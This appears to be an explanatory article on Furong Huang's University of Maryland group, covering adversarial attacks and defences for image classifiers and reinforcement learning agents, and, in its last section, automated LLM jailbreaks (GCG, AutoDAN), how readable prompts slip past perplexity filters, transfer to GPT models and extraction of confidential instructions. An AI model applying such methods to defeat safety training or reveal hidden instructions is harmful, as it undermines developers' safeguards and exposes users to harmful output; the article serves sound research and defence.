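# Furong Huang's research group at the University of Maryland: attacks, defences and stress tests for machine learning

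## What does the group study, and what does it mean for a model to be robust?

Computer scientist Furong Huang leads a machine learning research group at the University of Maryland, College Park. Much of the group's work concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a trained model performs when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. Interest in the subject grew rapidly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to a photograph that a person would hardly notice could make an image classifier mislabel it, even if the classifier had labelled the original correctly. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Huang's group has built attacks and defences for classifiers, language models and agents that learn by trial and error. It has also tested the hidden marks meant to identify AI-generated images.

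### From tensors to robots

Huang trained as an electrical engineer. In a University of Maryland interview, *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, she recalled that she had never heard of machine learning when her adviser suggested a course in it during the first year of her doctorate at the University of California, Irvine. She finished the doctorate in 2016 and spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, according to a 2024 biography from the ICLR conference. She then moved to the University of Maryland, which listed her as an associate professor of computer science in June 2026.

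Her early work, which did not involve attackers, includes *Discovery of Latent Factors in High-dimensional Data Using Tensor Methods* (Huang, 2016), her dissertation under Anima Anandkumar. It describes how to find hidden structure in unlabelled data, such as the topics in a large collection of documents. The method starts from simple statistics, such as how often three given words appear together, and arranges them in a tensor, a table with three or more indices where a matrix has two. Each hidden topic contributes one simple term to the tensor, so splitting the tensor into its terms recovers the topics. There is only one way to do this if the terms are at right angles to each other, whereas a matrix with equal eigenvalues can be split in many equally good ways.

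Finding that split means minimising a function with many saddle points, which are flat spots that are not minima, where an optimiser may stall. In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved that for a certain class of such functions, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, reaches a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps.

The group turned to robustness a few years later. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied image classifiers. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) attacked agents through what they observe, using a method named PA-AD. The group then moved to language models with *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which automatically produces readable jailbreak prompts, and to AI-generated content with WAVES (2024), a stress test for image watermarks.

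Robotics now takes up a good part of the group's effort. Huang has set up a laboratory with robot arms, four-legged robots and mobile manipulators. She told the University of Maryland that she is particularly interested in world models, models that anticipate the consequences of an agent's actions. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Advance Robotics to Perform Complex Household Tasks* reports that she and her Maryland colleague Tom Goldstein also lead a project on household robots, for which the chip maker Nvidia supplies computing equipment. The Maryland Robotics Center describes general-purpose models for robots as a central focus of her current work.

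### Whose work it is, and who pays for it

Almost all of these papers are collaborations between laboratories. Zeng was at the Technical University of Munich and shared first authorship with Chen Zhu of Maryland. *AutoDAN* has nine authors, six of whom worked at Adobe Research, where Sicheng Zhu, a Maryland student, did the work as an intern. Goldstein is a co-author on both of the classifier papers below and on WAVES. A sensible rule is to credit the group with papers that Huang co-wrote and on which someone from Maryland did a leading share of the work, though that credit is shared. The rule leaves out *TrustLLM*, a 2024 position paper on which Huang is one of several dozen authors.

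The first authors are mostly doctoral students, and the same names recur in the publication list at dblp, a computer science bibliography. Yanchao Sun, Yongyuan Liang and Xiangyu Liu worked on agents under attack. Michael-Andrei Panaitescu-Liess and Pankayaraj Pathmanathan have written mainly about data poisoning, tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Yuancheng Xu moved from classifiers to poisoned models that take both images and text as input. Bang An and Mucong Ding are listed first on WAVES, and Souradip Chakraborty is listed first on a paper about detecting machine-written text.

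Much of the group's funding comes from the American military. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) thank the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. They also thank the National Science Foundation, Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan.

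Newer grants fund research on language models. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave Huang $1 million to study how models evade their own safety rules through rewording and changes of context, according to the University of Maryland's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*.

### The threat model

Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It labels 85.65% of ordinary test photographs correctly. We can't say whether it is robust without first specifying a threat model, which states what an attacker can see, what they can change and by how much.

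Attacks differ first in their timing. An attacker at test time alters the photographs given to the finished classifier but not the classifier itself. An attacker at training time adds doctored pictures to the training set, so that the finished classifier mistakes, for example, every truck with a yellow sticker for a ship. A defence against one kind of attack may not work against the other.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make a mistake more likely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit photographs and read the labels, or prepare the attack on another model and hope it also works on this one. Researchers usually test defences against white-box attackers, because a defence that relies on secrecy may fail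 once its details leak.

The last ingredient is the attack budget, written ε. Treat the photograph as a list $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel, and let $\delta$ be the list of changes. The most common rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which means that no single number may change by more than ε. The customary value for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. On attacked photographs the classifier of Xu and colleagues gets 79.08% right at a budget of 2/255, 53.20% at 8/255 and 16.12% at 16/255. So one and the same classifier looks fairly sturdy or nearly defenceless, depending on a number that the tester picked.

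The rule is also a convention, chosen because it is easy to compute with. Tilting the photograph or sticking a label on the truck changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, and these figures don't measure how well the classifier would perform on such images.

That classifier owes its robustness to adversarial training, the standard defence. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average error, or loss $l$, as small as possible. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average:

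$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} l\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $y$ the correct label. In practice the trainer alternates between two jobs. To attack a photograph, the trainer computes which direction of change raises the loss fastest for each pixel, moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats this ten times or so. This procedure goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Then the trainer updates the model on the altered photographs and starts again with fresh ones.

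### What a failed attack proves

Nobody can compute the inner maximum in that formula exactly for a large network. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to eight steps in either direction, a single picture has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Xu and colleagues define the margin $R(x)$ of a correctly labelled photograph as its distance to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the classifier's answer changes. A photograph is safe at budget ε when its margin is larger than ε. If an attacker finds a mislabelled copy at distance $d$, the margin is at most $d$. A failed attack doesn't establish anything about the margin, because the photograph may be safe or the search may have been poor.

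A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. The figure of 53.20% measures empirical robustness, meaning that no attack tried so far succeeds on that share of the photographs. Xu and colleagues obtained it with AutoAttack, a set of different attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The figure is still an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it and no attack could raise it. In 2018, for example, Anish Athalye and colleagues broke a series of published defences. Zeng and colleagues point out that adversarial training was among the few to survive.

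Certified robustness requires a proof that covers every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. In a simple certificate, let $\phi(x)$ be the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that the label is right as long as $\phi$ stays above zero. If one can prove that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ never changes $\phi$ by more than $L\epsilon$, for some constant $L$, then no attack with a budget below $\phi(x)/L$ can change the label. For deep networks, the provable $L$ tends to be so large that the guarantee covers only perturbations too small to matter. More sophisticated certificates do better, but they typically guarantee fewer photographs than attacks fail to break, and the number that are actually robust lies between the two counts. The classifier results of Huang's group are empirical.

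### Two ways to train a sturdier classifier

Both classifier papers start from the criticism that adversarial training treats every photograph alike, although some are much closer to the decision boundary than others.

Zeng and colleagues studied an attacker who chooses which photographs to attack. In training, they multiplied each photograph's loss by $e^{-\alpha m}$, where $m$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in a wrong one. This gives more weight to photographs that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. They used the same weights to simulate the attacker at test time. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an accuracy of 53.38% against an attacker who treats all photographs alike, but 19.78% against the attacker who chooses. Adding the new weighting to training raised the latter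 figure to 23.62%.

Much of the fall from 53 to 20 comes from the way the score is weighted. The simulated attacker uses $\alpha = 2$ and computes the weights after the perturbation, so a photograph that the classifier now confidently gets wrong can count up to about 55 times as much as one it still confidently gets right. Any classifier that makes mistakes would lose accuracy under this scoring. The gain of about four points for the new training method is more informative, although a classifier could also improve its score by becoming less confident in all its answers, without changing a single label.

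Xu and colleagues say that this weighting, like several others, relies on an indirect measure of distance, because a large gap in the classifier's outputs does not guarantee a large gap in the space of images. They worked with the margin itself, and first measured how the boundary moves during one step of ordinary adversarial training on two partly trained classifiers. Among the photographs with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of them for one classifier and 29.4% for the other, although the training is meant to move it further away.

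Their remedy, DyART, gives each photograph a penalty that shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the photographs with the smallest margins influence training most. Calculating the exact margin at every step would take too long, so they use a smoothed version that is never larger than the true one. At 8/255, DyART reached 54.69%, against 53.20% for adversarial training and 54.28% for TRADES. At 12/255 and 16/255, TRADES was ahead by a little under one point. Adding artificially generated training pictures raised DyART to 63.89%, a much larger gain than DyART made over the older methods.

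### From one photograph to a chain of decisions

Now let the model steer something. An agent that plays an Atari game also receives an image, the screen, but it answers with a move of the joystick, and the move affects which screen comes next. Researchers describe this with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$ and the agent chooses an action $a$. The world then pays a reward $R(s,a)$ and passes to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, and the value of the policy is the total reward that it can expect from a given starting state:

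$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The same threat model applies, with one addition. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, the attacker knows the victim's policy and replaces each observation $s$ with an altered one, $h(s)$, which must be within ε of the original. The attacker changes only the agent's observations, not the environment itself. The agent therefore acts as if it followed a different policy, $\pi_h$, and its worst-case value is the lowest $V^{\pi_h}$ that any permitted $h$ can produce.

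The attacker's budget applies afresh at every step, but the damage accumulates because a bad move can put the agent somewhere it would never otherwise have gone. Mislabelling a photograph, by contrast, is a single mistake. Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who only stops the agent from taking its best action at each step. This attacker may do less harm than one who allows some good moves but leads the agent into a trap, so an agent that withstands the first attacker can still have a very low worst-case value.

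## How can an agent be misled through its observations, and how can it be trained to cope?

A car that navigates by GPS may drive into a wall if its position readings are off by a few metres. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* to introduce the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an attacker falsifies the agent's observations but does not change the world itself. Huang's group later adopted this setting.

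An ordinary decision process always has a policy that does at least as well as any other from every starting state. With an attacker, there may be no such policy, at least among those that use only the current observation, because protecting the agent in one state can mean giving up reward in another. In a three-state example, the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward under attack, while a random policy still earns some.

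Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. If $h^*$ is the strongest permitted attack, then

$$\max_s \big[V^\pi(s) - V^{\pi_{h^*}}(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here $B(s)$ is the set of permitted observations, $D_{TV}$ is the share of probability that the false observation moves from some actions to others, and $\alpha$ is $2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward. The limit is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $\alpha$ is 19,802, yet no agent can lose more than 100 in total. The limit is therefore informative only if the attack moves less than about half a percent of the probability.

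Still, it suggests penalising the agent during training whenever a permitted change to its observation would change its action much. Adding this penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gives SA-PPO. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose robots earn reward mainly by moving forward, a one-legged robot called Hopper trained with SA-PPO scored about 3,700 without an attack and 1,224 under the strongest of five attacks, against 734 for ordinary PPO. Simply training on attacked observations, as one would with photographs, worked badly. When half of the training steps were attacked, Hopper scored 174 even without an attack afterwards.

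### An attacker that plans ahead

Most attacks at the time computed each false observation separately, often just to stop the agent from taking its best action. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left earns 3 points and leads over a narrow bridge to 5 more. Going right earns nothing at the fork but leads across open ground to the same 5. An attacker who looks only one step ahead makes the robot turn right, which cuts its total from 8 to 5. An attacker who plans further ahead lets the robot go left, then shifts its view by a few centimetres on the bridge so that it steps off the edge and loses 100, for a total of −97.

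*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) finds such plans by treating the attack as a reinforcement learning problem. If the victim's policy stays fixed, the victim and its environment together form a new decision process. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the attacker. Later papers call this method SA-RL.

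In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid with a goal and several traps follows a policy computed exactly, without a neural network. An attacker who can shift the agent's perceived position by only one cell can still drive it into a trap repeatedly. The weakness can therefore lie in the policy itself, and making a network smoother would not remove it.

An ordinary PPO agent scored 5,687 on Ant, MuJoCo's four-legged robot. The strongest attack before SA-RL cut the score to 268, with the robot hardly moving forward. SA-RL cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

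The matching defence, ATLA, alternates between training the attacker against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed attacker. Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents a memory, because past observations can help an agent work out its true state. On Ant, the worst score across six types of attack was 33 for ATLA without memory, 716 with memory, and 3,765 with both memory and the SA-PPO penalty. SA-PPO alone reached 2,511, so on this robot the penalty contributed more than training against an attacker did. On the two-legged Walker2d, ATLA with memory but no penalty scored 3,219, compared with 2,908 for SA-PPO.

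### Changing the policy instead of the picture

An SA-RL attacker in an Atari game must produce an entire altered screen at every step, and learning to do so by trial and error is slow. The altered screen matters only through the action the victim takes in response, so the attack in effect replaces the victim's policy $\pi$ with a different policy, $\pi_h$. Because a screen has thousands of pixels but an Atari agent has at most 18 actions, PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues, first searches for the most harmful change of policy and then computes the pixel changes needed to cause it.

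It divides the work between a "director", which learns, and an "actor", which only computes. The director looks at the true state and names a direction $d$ in which to push the victim's action probabilities, for example away from "up" and towards "down". The actor then looks for the permitted observation that pushes them furthest that way:

$$g(d,s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \|\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\| \quad \text{with } \pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s) \text{ pointing along } d.$$

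The victim acts on this observation, and the director updates its policy using the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, the director picks an action and the actor searches for the observation that makes the victim prefer that action by the widest margin. This is much like making a classifier give a chosen wrong label.

The attack pushes the policy as far as possible because the outer boundary of the set of policies within the attacker's reach always contains the worst of them, as Sun and colleagues proved. If the action probabilities in one state change along a straight line while the rest of the policy stays fixed, the policy's value never dips and then recovers, so it is lowest at one end of the line. Sun and colleagues used the boundary result to derive their optimality theorem: a director that plays its own decision process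 perfectly, together with an actor that solves its problem exactly, produces the strongest attack that the budget allows. SA-RL's formulation has the same property, but its adversary has to choose every pixel.

The difference in size shows in Pong, where an undisturbed agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, wins 21 to 0. At a budget of ε = 0.0002, PA-AD lowered the agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. SA-RL, with the same number of training steps, lowered it only to 20. Even a simple one-step attack lowered it to −10, so SA-RL had evidently failed to learn.

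A budget of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one brightness step, so an ordinary digital image can't store a change that small. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software after it has rescaled the image.

On Ant, where each observation has 111 numbers, PA-AD cut the reward from 5,687 to −2,580, while SA-RL cut it to −872. On the running robot HalfCheetah, where each observation has only 17 numbers, SA-RL was stronger, with a reward of −660 against PA-AD's −356. Both methods can in theory find the strongest attack, so PA-AD must have missed it on HalfCheetah. The theorem describes the best possible outcome of the search and does not guarantee that training will find it. The true worst-case reward may therefore be lower than the measured one, just as a classifier's true worst-case accuracy may be lower than its measured accuracy under attack.

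PA-AD also needs white-box access, because its actor uses the victim's network in its calculations. SA-RL only has to run the victim and record the rewards. A developer testing their own robot has white-box access, but an outsider might have to prepare the attack on a copy of the victim, an approach Sun and colleagues did not test.

They attacked agents that earlier methods had hardened. The SA-PPO version of Ant scored 2,511 under SA-RL but −1,296 under PA-AD. The ATLA version, here with memory and the penalty, fell from 3,765 under SA-RL to 220 under PA-AD. They then trained agents against PA-AD instead of SA-RL, a method called PA-ATLA. The resulting Ant agent scored 2,986 under PA-AD, though this is probably inflated because it had trained against the same kind of attacker. Under SA-RL, it scored slightly less than ATLA, 3,694 against 3,765.

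### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training a second learner as the attacker roughly doubles the training required, because the attacker needs experience of its own. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces WocaR-RL, a method that estimates the worst-case value from experience the agent has already collected.

It starts from the Bellman backup, the standard step by which agents learn values. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the agent will do next. WocaR-RL replaces "what the agent will do next" with the worst thing that an attacker could make it do:

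$$(\underline{\mathcal T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = \mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s',\pi)} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The set $A_{adv}(s',\pi)$ contains every action that the policy would choose for some permitted observation of the next state $s'$. Repeating this backup converges to a single fixed point, which is the value of each action under the strongest attack.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where two actions end the episode, one worth 10 and the other worth 2. The discount factor is 0.9. Without an attack, the policy chooses the action worth 10, so the first action's value is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. If a permitted perturbation can make the policy choose the action worth 2, the first action's value under attack is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. If no perturbation within the attacker's budget could do this, the value under attack would also be 10. The agent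 can therefore raise its worst-case value either by becoming harder to fool in that state or by avoiding it.

Finding $A_{adv}$ exactly would require checking every permitted observation. Convex relaxation avoids this by passing the whole range of observations through the network at once, replacing the true set of outputs at each layer with a simpler and somewhat larger one. The final set contains every action that the attacker can provoke and perhaps some that they can't. If it wrongly includes a third action worth 0, the target in the example drops from 2.8 to 1. Wrongly included actions can only lower the result, so the fixed point is a lower bound on the worst-case value. In practice, a neural network learns these values from samples and can err in either direction, so the estimate, which guides training, does not certify the finished agent.

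WocaR-RL trains the policy to score well on both the ordinary and the worst-case value. It also penalises changes of action, as SA-PPO does, but multiplies the penalty in each state by an importance weight,

$$w(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The weight is the gap in value between the best and worst actions, because an agent most needs to be steady where a mistake does the most harm. In Pong, the weight is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle, and small when the ball is far away and any move will do.

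In the Atari game BankHeist, with a budget of 3/255, WocaR-RL scored 754 points under PA-AD, against 489 for SA-DQN, the DQN counterpart of SA-PPO, and 508 for RADIAL-DQN, which also trains on bounds on the network's outputs. Under a ten-step PGD attack, all three scored between 1,176 and 1,214, so that test alone would have made them look about equally robust. WocaR-RL took about 18 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN and 17 for RADIAL-DQN. On three of the four MuJoCo robots, it needed half as many training steps as ATLA.

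The robots also learned to move differently. PA-ATLA's Walker hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspected was a sign of overfitting to one attacker. WocaR-RL's Walker lowered its body.

### Changing attacks, steady drifts and false messages

An agent trained to expect the worst at every step may be too cautious under ordinary conditions. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore trained several policies and let the agent choose among them after deployment. They looked for non-dominated policies, which no mixture of the others can match against every attacker. The agent draws one at random at the start of each episode, gradually favouring those that have earned more reward. With five policies, the agent scored 4,312 on Ant under the PA-AD attack, compared with 3,164 for WocaR-RL, and it also scored higher without an attack.

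| Training method, Ant at ε = 0.15 | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,596 | 3,822 | 3,164 |
| Non-dominated policies | 5,769 | 4,524 | 4,312 |

Liu and colleagues appear to have reused the PA-AD paper's averages for ATLA and PA-ATLA rather than measuring them again, since the figures are identical. Their method takes about twice as long to train as PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL. It can also need hundreds of episodes to settle on the best policy, which is fine for a simulated Ant but less so for a physical robot that a fall could break. They also proved that in some problems the number of policies in any near-optimal set must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, although three policies were enough to beat the older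 methods in their tests.

The ordinary budget also lets an attacker push one way at one step and the opposite way at the next, which wind and many sensor faults don't do. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds a second limit, usually a fifth of ε, on how much the perturbation may change between steps. Its defence, GRAD, builds up populations of agents and attackers. In each round it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing attackers and a new attacker against a mixture of the agents. Under these linked perturbations of the observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest earlier method's.

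Every linked attack is also allowed under the ordinary budget, so a perfect attacker would do at least as much damage if the extra limit were loosened. Yet when Liang and colleagues loosened it, the attacks they trained against WocaR-RL did less damage, because the search over the larger set missed attacks that were found in the smaller one. WocaR-RL's reward under an ordinary learned attack can therefore make it look more robust than it is.

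False messages call for a different threat model because they can differ greatly from the true ones. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) considers teams of agents that share what they observe. An attacker can completely rewrite fewer than half of the messages that an agent receives. The defence trains a policy to act on small random subsets of messages. At test time, the agent runs this policy on every subset of that size and takes the majority choice, or the median for continuous actions such as speed.

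In a team of ten, each agent receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two messages are false, 21 pairs remain clean. Because that is more than half, the median must lie within the range of actions that clean pairs recommend, whatever the false messages contain. With groups of three, only 35 of 84 would be clean and the guarantee would fail. Larger groups give the agent more information but reduce the number of false messages it can tolerate. In two simulated tasks with nine and ten agents, reward under one or two attackers stayed close to its level without an attack. Unlike the scores in the table, the guarantee is a form of certified robustness, but it does not ensure that the actions recommended by clean messages are good.

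### From simulators to sensors

Most work on observation attacks assumes bounded noise, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey led from Carnegie Mellon University. This assumption is useful in robotics because a policy that withstands every perturbation up to ε also withstands any sensor error of that size, whatever its cause. But the MuJoCo experiments do not prove that their agents have this property, and many real errors are larger. A GPS receiver, for example, can be off by a street. Liang and colleagues note that WocaR-RL does not cover patch attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign.

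We also can't infer how much damage ordinary noise would do from the damage done by a learned attacker. Random perturbations with the same budget as PA-AD lowered the unprotected Ant's reward only from 5,687 to 5,261, although Hopper lost about a third of its reward. The MuJoCo budgets also apply to rescaled observations, so an engineer would have to convert a budget of 0.15 into degrees of joint angle or metres per second before comparing it with the errors of the actual sensors.

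All of these experiments took place in simulation, and members of Huang's group ran the later tests of WocaR-RL themselves. GRAD comes closest to modelling how physical disturbances behave, but its robots received readings such as joint positions and speeds instead of camera images. Liang and colleagues left camera input and real-world use to future work.

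## How can a language model's safety training be defeated, and what did AutoDAN show?

A chatbot starts out as a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, some of it harmful. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

The threat model for photographs and robots only partly fits chatbots. It limits the attacker to a budget ε, but a chatbot user can type anything, and the harmful request is in plain view. In practice, the main limit is that a filter may stop a strange-looking prompt before it reaches the model.

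In early 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand. They invented a scenario, often a role-play, and posted it online if it worked. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Such prompts read like ordinary English, but each took some ingenuity to write, and companies could block the ones they knew about.

### Automatic attacks and the filter that caught them

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for prompts that defeat safety training. Their method, GCG, adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. It looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that begins that way usually goes on to answer. Tokens can't be changed slightly, as pixels can, so GCG uses the model's internals to guess which token swaps are promising, tries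 some of them and keeps the best.

The attacker needs white-box access only to the model used to prepare the string. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, one string prepared on 25 harmful requests worked on 98% of 100 new ones. Zou and colleagues also tested strings prepared on several open models against commercial chatbots. At least one of their strings worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of requests to GPT-4, but only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2.

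The strings were gibberish, which suggested a simple defence. Alon and Kamfonas, and separately Jain, Goldstein and colleagues, proposed measuring each prompt's perplexity and stopping those that score too high. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick from 12 equally likely tokens. The median for ordinary user prompts was 126 in one large collection. GCG's strings for Vicuna averaged 287,884, which is more than the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. So the model found them even less likely than if it had been guessing blindly.

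### Writing the attack one readable token at a time

By the summer of 2023, there were few readable attacks, and those that could be generated in unlimited numbers were easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues designed AutoDAN to be both automatic and readable. GCG starts with a string of fixed length and changes tokens anywhere in it, but changing an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. AutoDAN builds its text from left to right, as a language model does, and finishes each token before starting the next.

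AutoDAN scores each candidate token on readability, measured by its log-probability given the text so far, and on how much it raises the chance that the model will begin its reply by agreeing. It uses a quick estimate of both scores to make a shortlist, then calculates them properly for the shortlisted tokens and picks from those that score highest. The shortlist has to take readability into account because one based on the second score alone contains hardly any tokens that make sense.

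The balance between the two goals shifts automatically, so the attack steers the text where more than one token would read well. Suppose two candidate tokens have readability scores of −1.0 and −1.2, and the second earns a bonus of 0.5 because it is better for the attack. Its total is now −0.7, so it wins, and the text still reads well because either token would have fitted. If the scores were −0.05 and −6, the same bonus would lift the second token only to −5.5, and the first would win. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the word "by", which almost anything can follow, and "by inject", which can sensibly continue with almost nothing but "ing".

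The researchers prepared each prompt on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 25 others. The tests used a perplexity filter, set to flag 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. They also ran a version of GCG with a readability term in its final selection step.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Success, no filter | Success, with filter | Average perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request alone | 4.0% | 4.0% | – |
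| GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 287,884 |
| GCG with readability term | 86.9% | 21.1% | 1,143 |
| AutoDAN | 88.0% | 88.0% | 12 |

AutoDAN's text is more predictable than most of what real users type, so a stricter filter wouldn't help much. To push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would need a false positive rate of more than 90%. Results on two other open models support the same conclusion. However, one of them, Pythia-12B, complied with 84% of the harmful requests without any attack, so AutoDAN's 95.5% success rate on that model is weak evidence of the attack's effect.

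AutoDAN also generalised better than GCG from little data, even without a filter. When Zhu and colleagues prepared each prompt on a single harmful request, AutoDAN's prompts worked on 77.6% of new requests to Vicuna, and GCG's worked on 44.0%. By changing the search's goal, they also got Vicuna to reveal the confidential instructions that an app developer had given it. This worked in 95.6% of cases, compared with 2% when they simply asked for the instructions.

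### What "interpretable" means

Zhu and colleagues call their attack interpretable because a person can read the prompts and recognise a strategy. Some set the request in a fictional world, in another language or in computer code. Others make many detailed demands about the format of the answer. People had already found both strategies by hand, but AutoDAN found them from scratch, without examples.

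The two strategies match two explanations of jailbreaks that Alexander Wei and colleagues had proposed. One is that safety training may not cover unusual settings that the model can otherwise handle. The other is that the model's training to follow instructions may conflict with its training to refuse, and enough detailed instructions may lead it to comply.

Sorted examples are fairly weak evidence for either explanation. A prompt that reads like a role-play may work because of the role-play, or because of particular words that the search happened to choose. One could find out by rewording the prompt but keeping the strategy, and seeing whether it still works. But the better results on new requests suggest that readable prompts depend less than gibberish ones on the quirks of one request.

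### Do the attacks carry over to other models?

Zhu and colleagues developed prompts using only Vicuna-7B, then sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service. AutoDAN's prompts jailbroke GPT-3.5 in 66.1% of cases and GPT-4 in 29.4%, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG. With Azure's filter on harmful responses applied, AutoDAN's success rates fell only to 58.9% and 28.9%.

GCG did far worse here than in the tests by Zou and colleagues, who prepared their strings on several models and counted a success if any of several strings worked. Even one string, the better of those they prepared on two sizes of Vicuna, reached about 34% on both GPT models. AutoDAN's advantage therefore applies to an attacker who has only one model to practise on, and the comparison doesn't show which method would do better with more than one.

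Success rates also depend on how successes are counted. In most of their tests, Zhu and colleagues counted a reply as a success unless it began with one of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Off-topic replies could therefore count as successes, so they labelled 600 replies to AutoDAN prompts by hand to see how often this happened.

| Model | No refusal phrase | GPT-4 as judge | Human labels |
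|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.0% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 23.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% |

They put the overstatement at 10, 15 and 9 percentage points, the gap between the first two columns. Measured against the human labels, it is about 11, 16 and 13 points. For GPT-4, that larger overstatement is more than half of the apparent successes, because GPT-4 often seemed to go along with a request and then turned to something harmless. If the same proportion held for the 29.4% above, the real figure would be nearer 13%, still more than GCG's zero.

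Even people found some replies hard to judge. For example, when asked for a false news story that would cause panic, GPT-4 wrote that NASA had found small green humanoids on Mars. The human labels were uncertain for 48 of the 600 replies.

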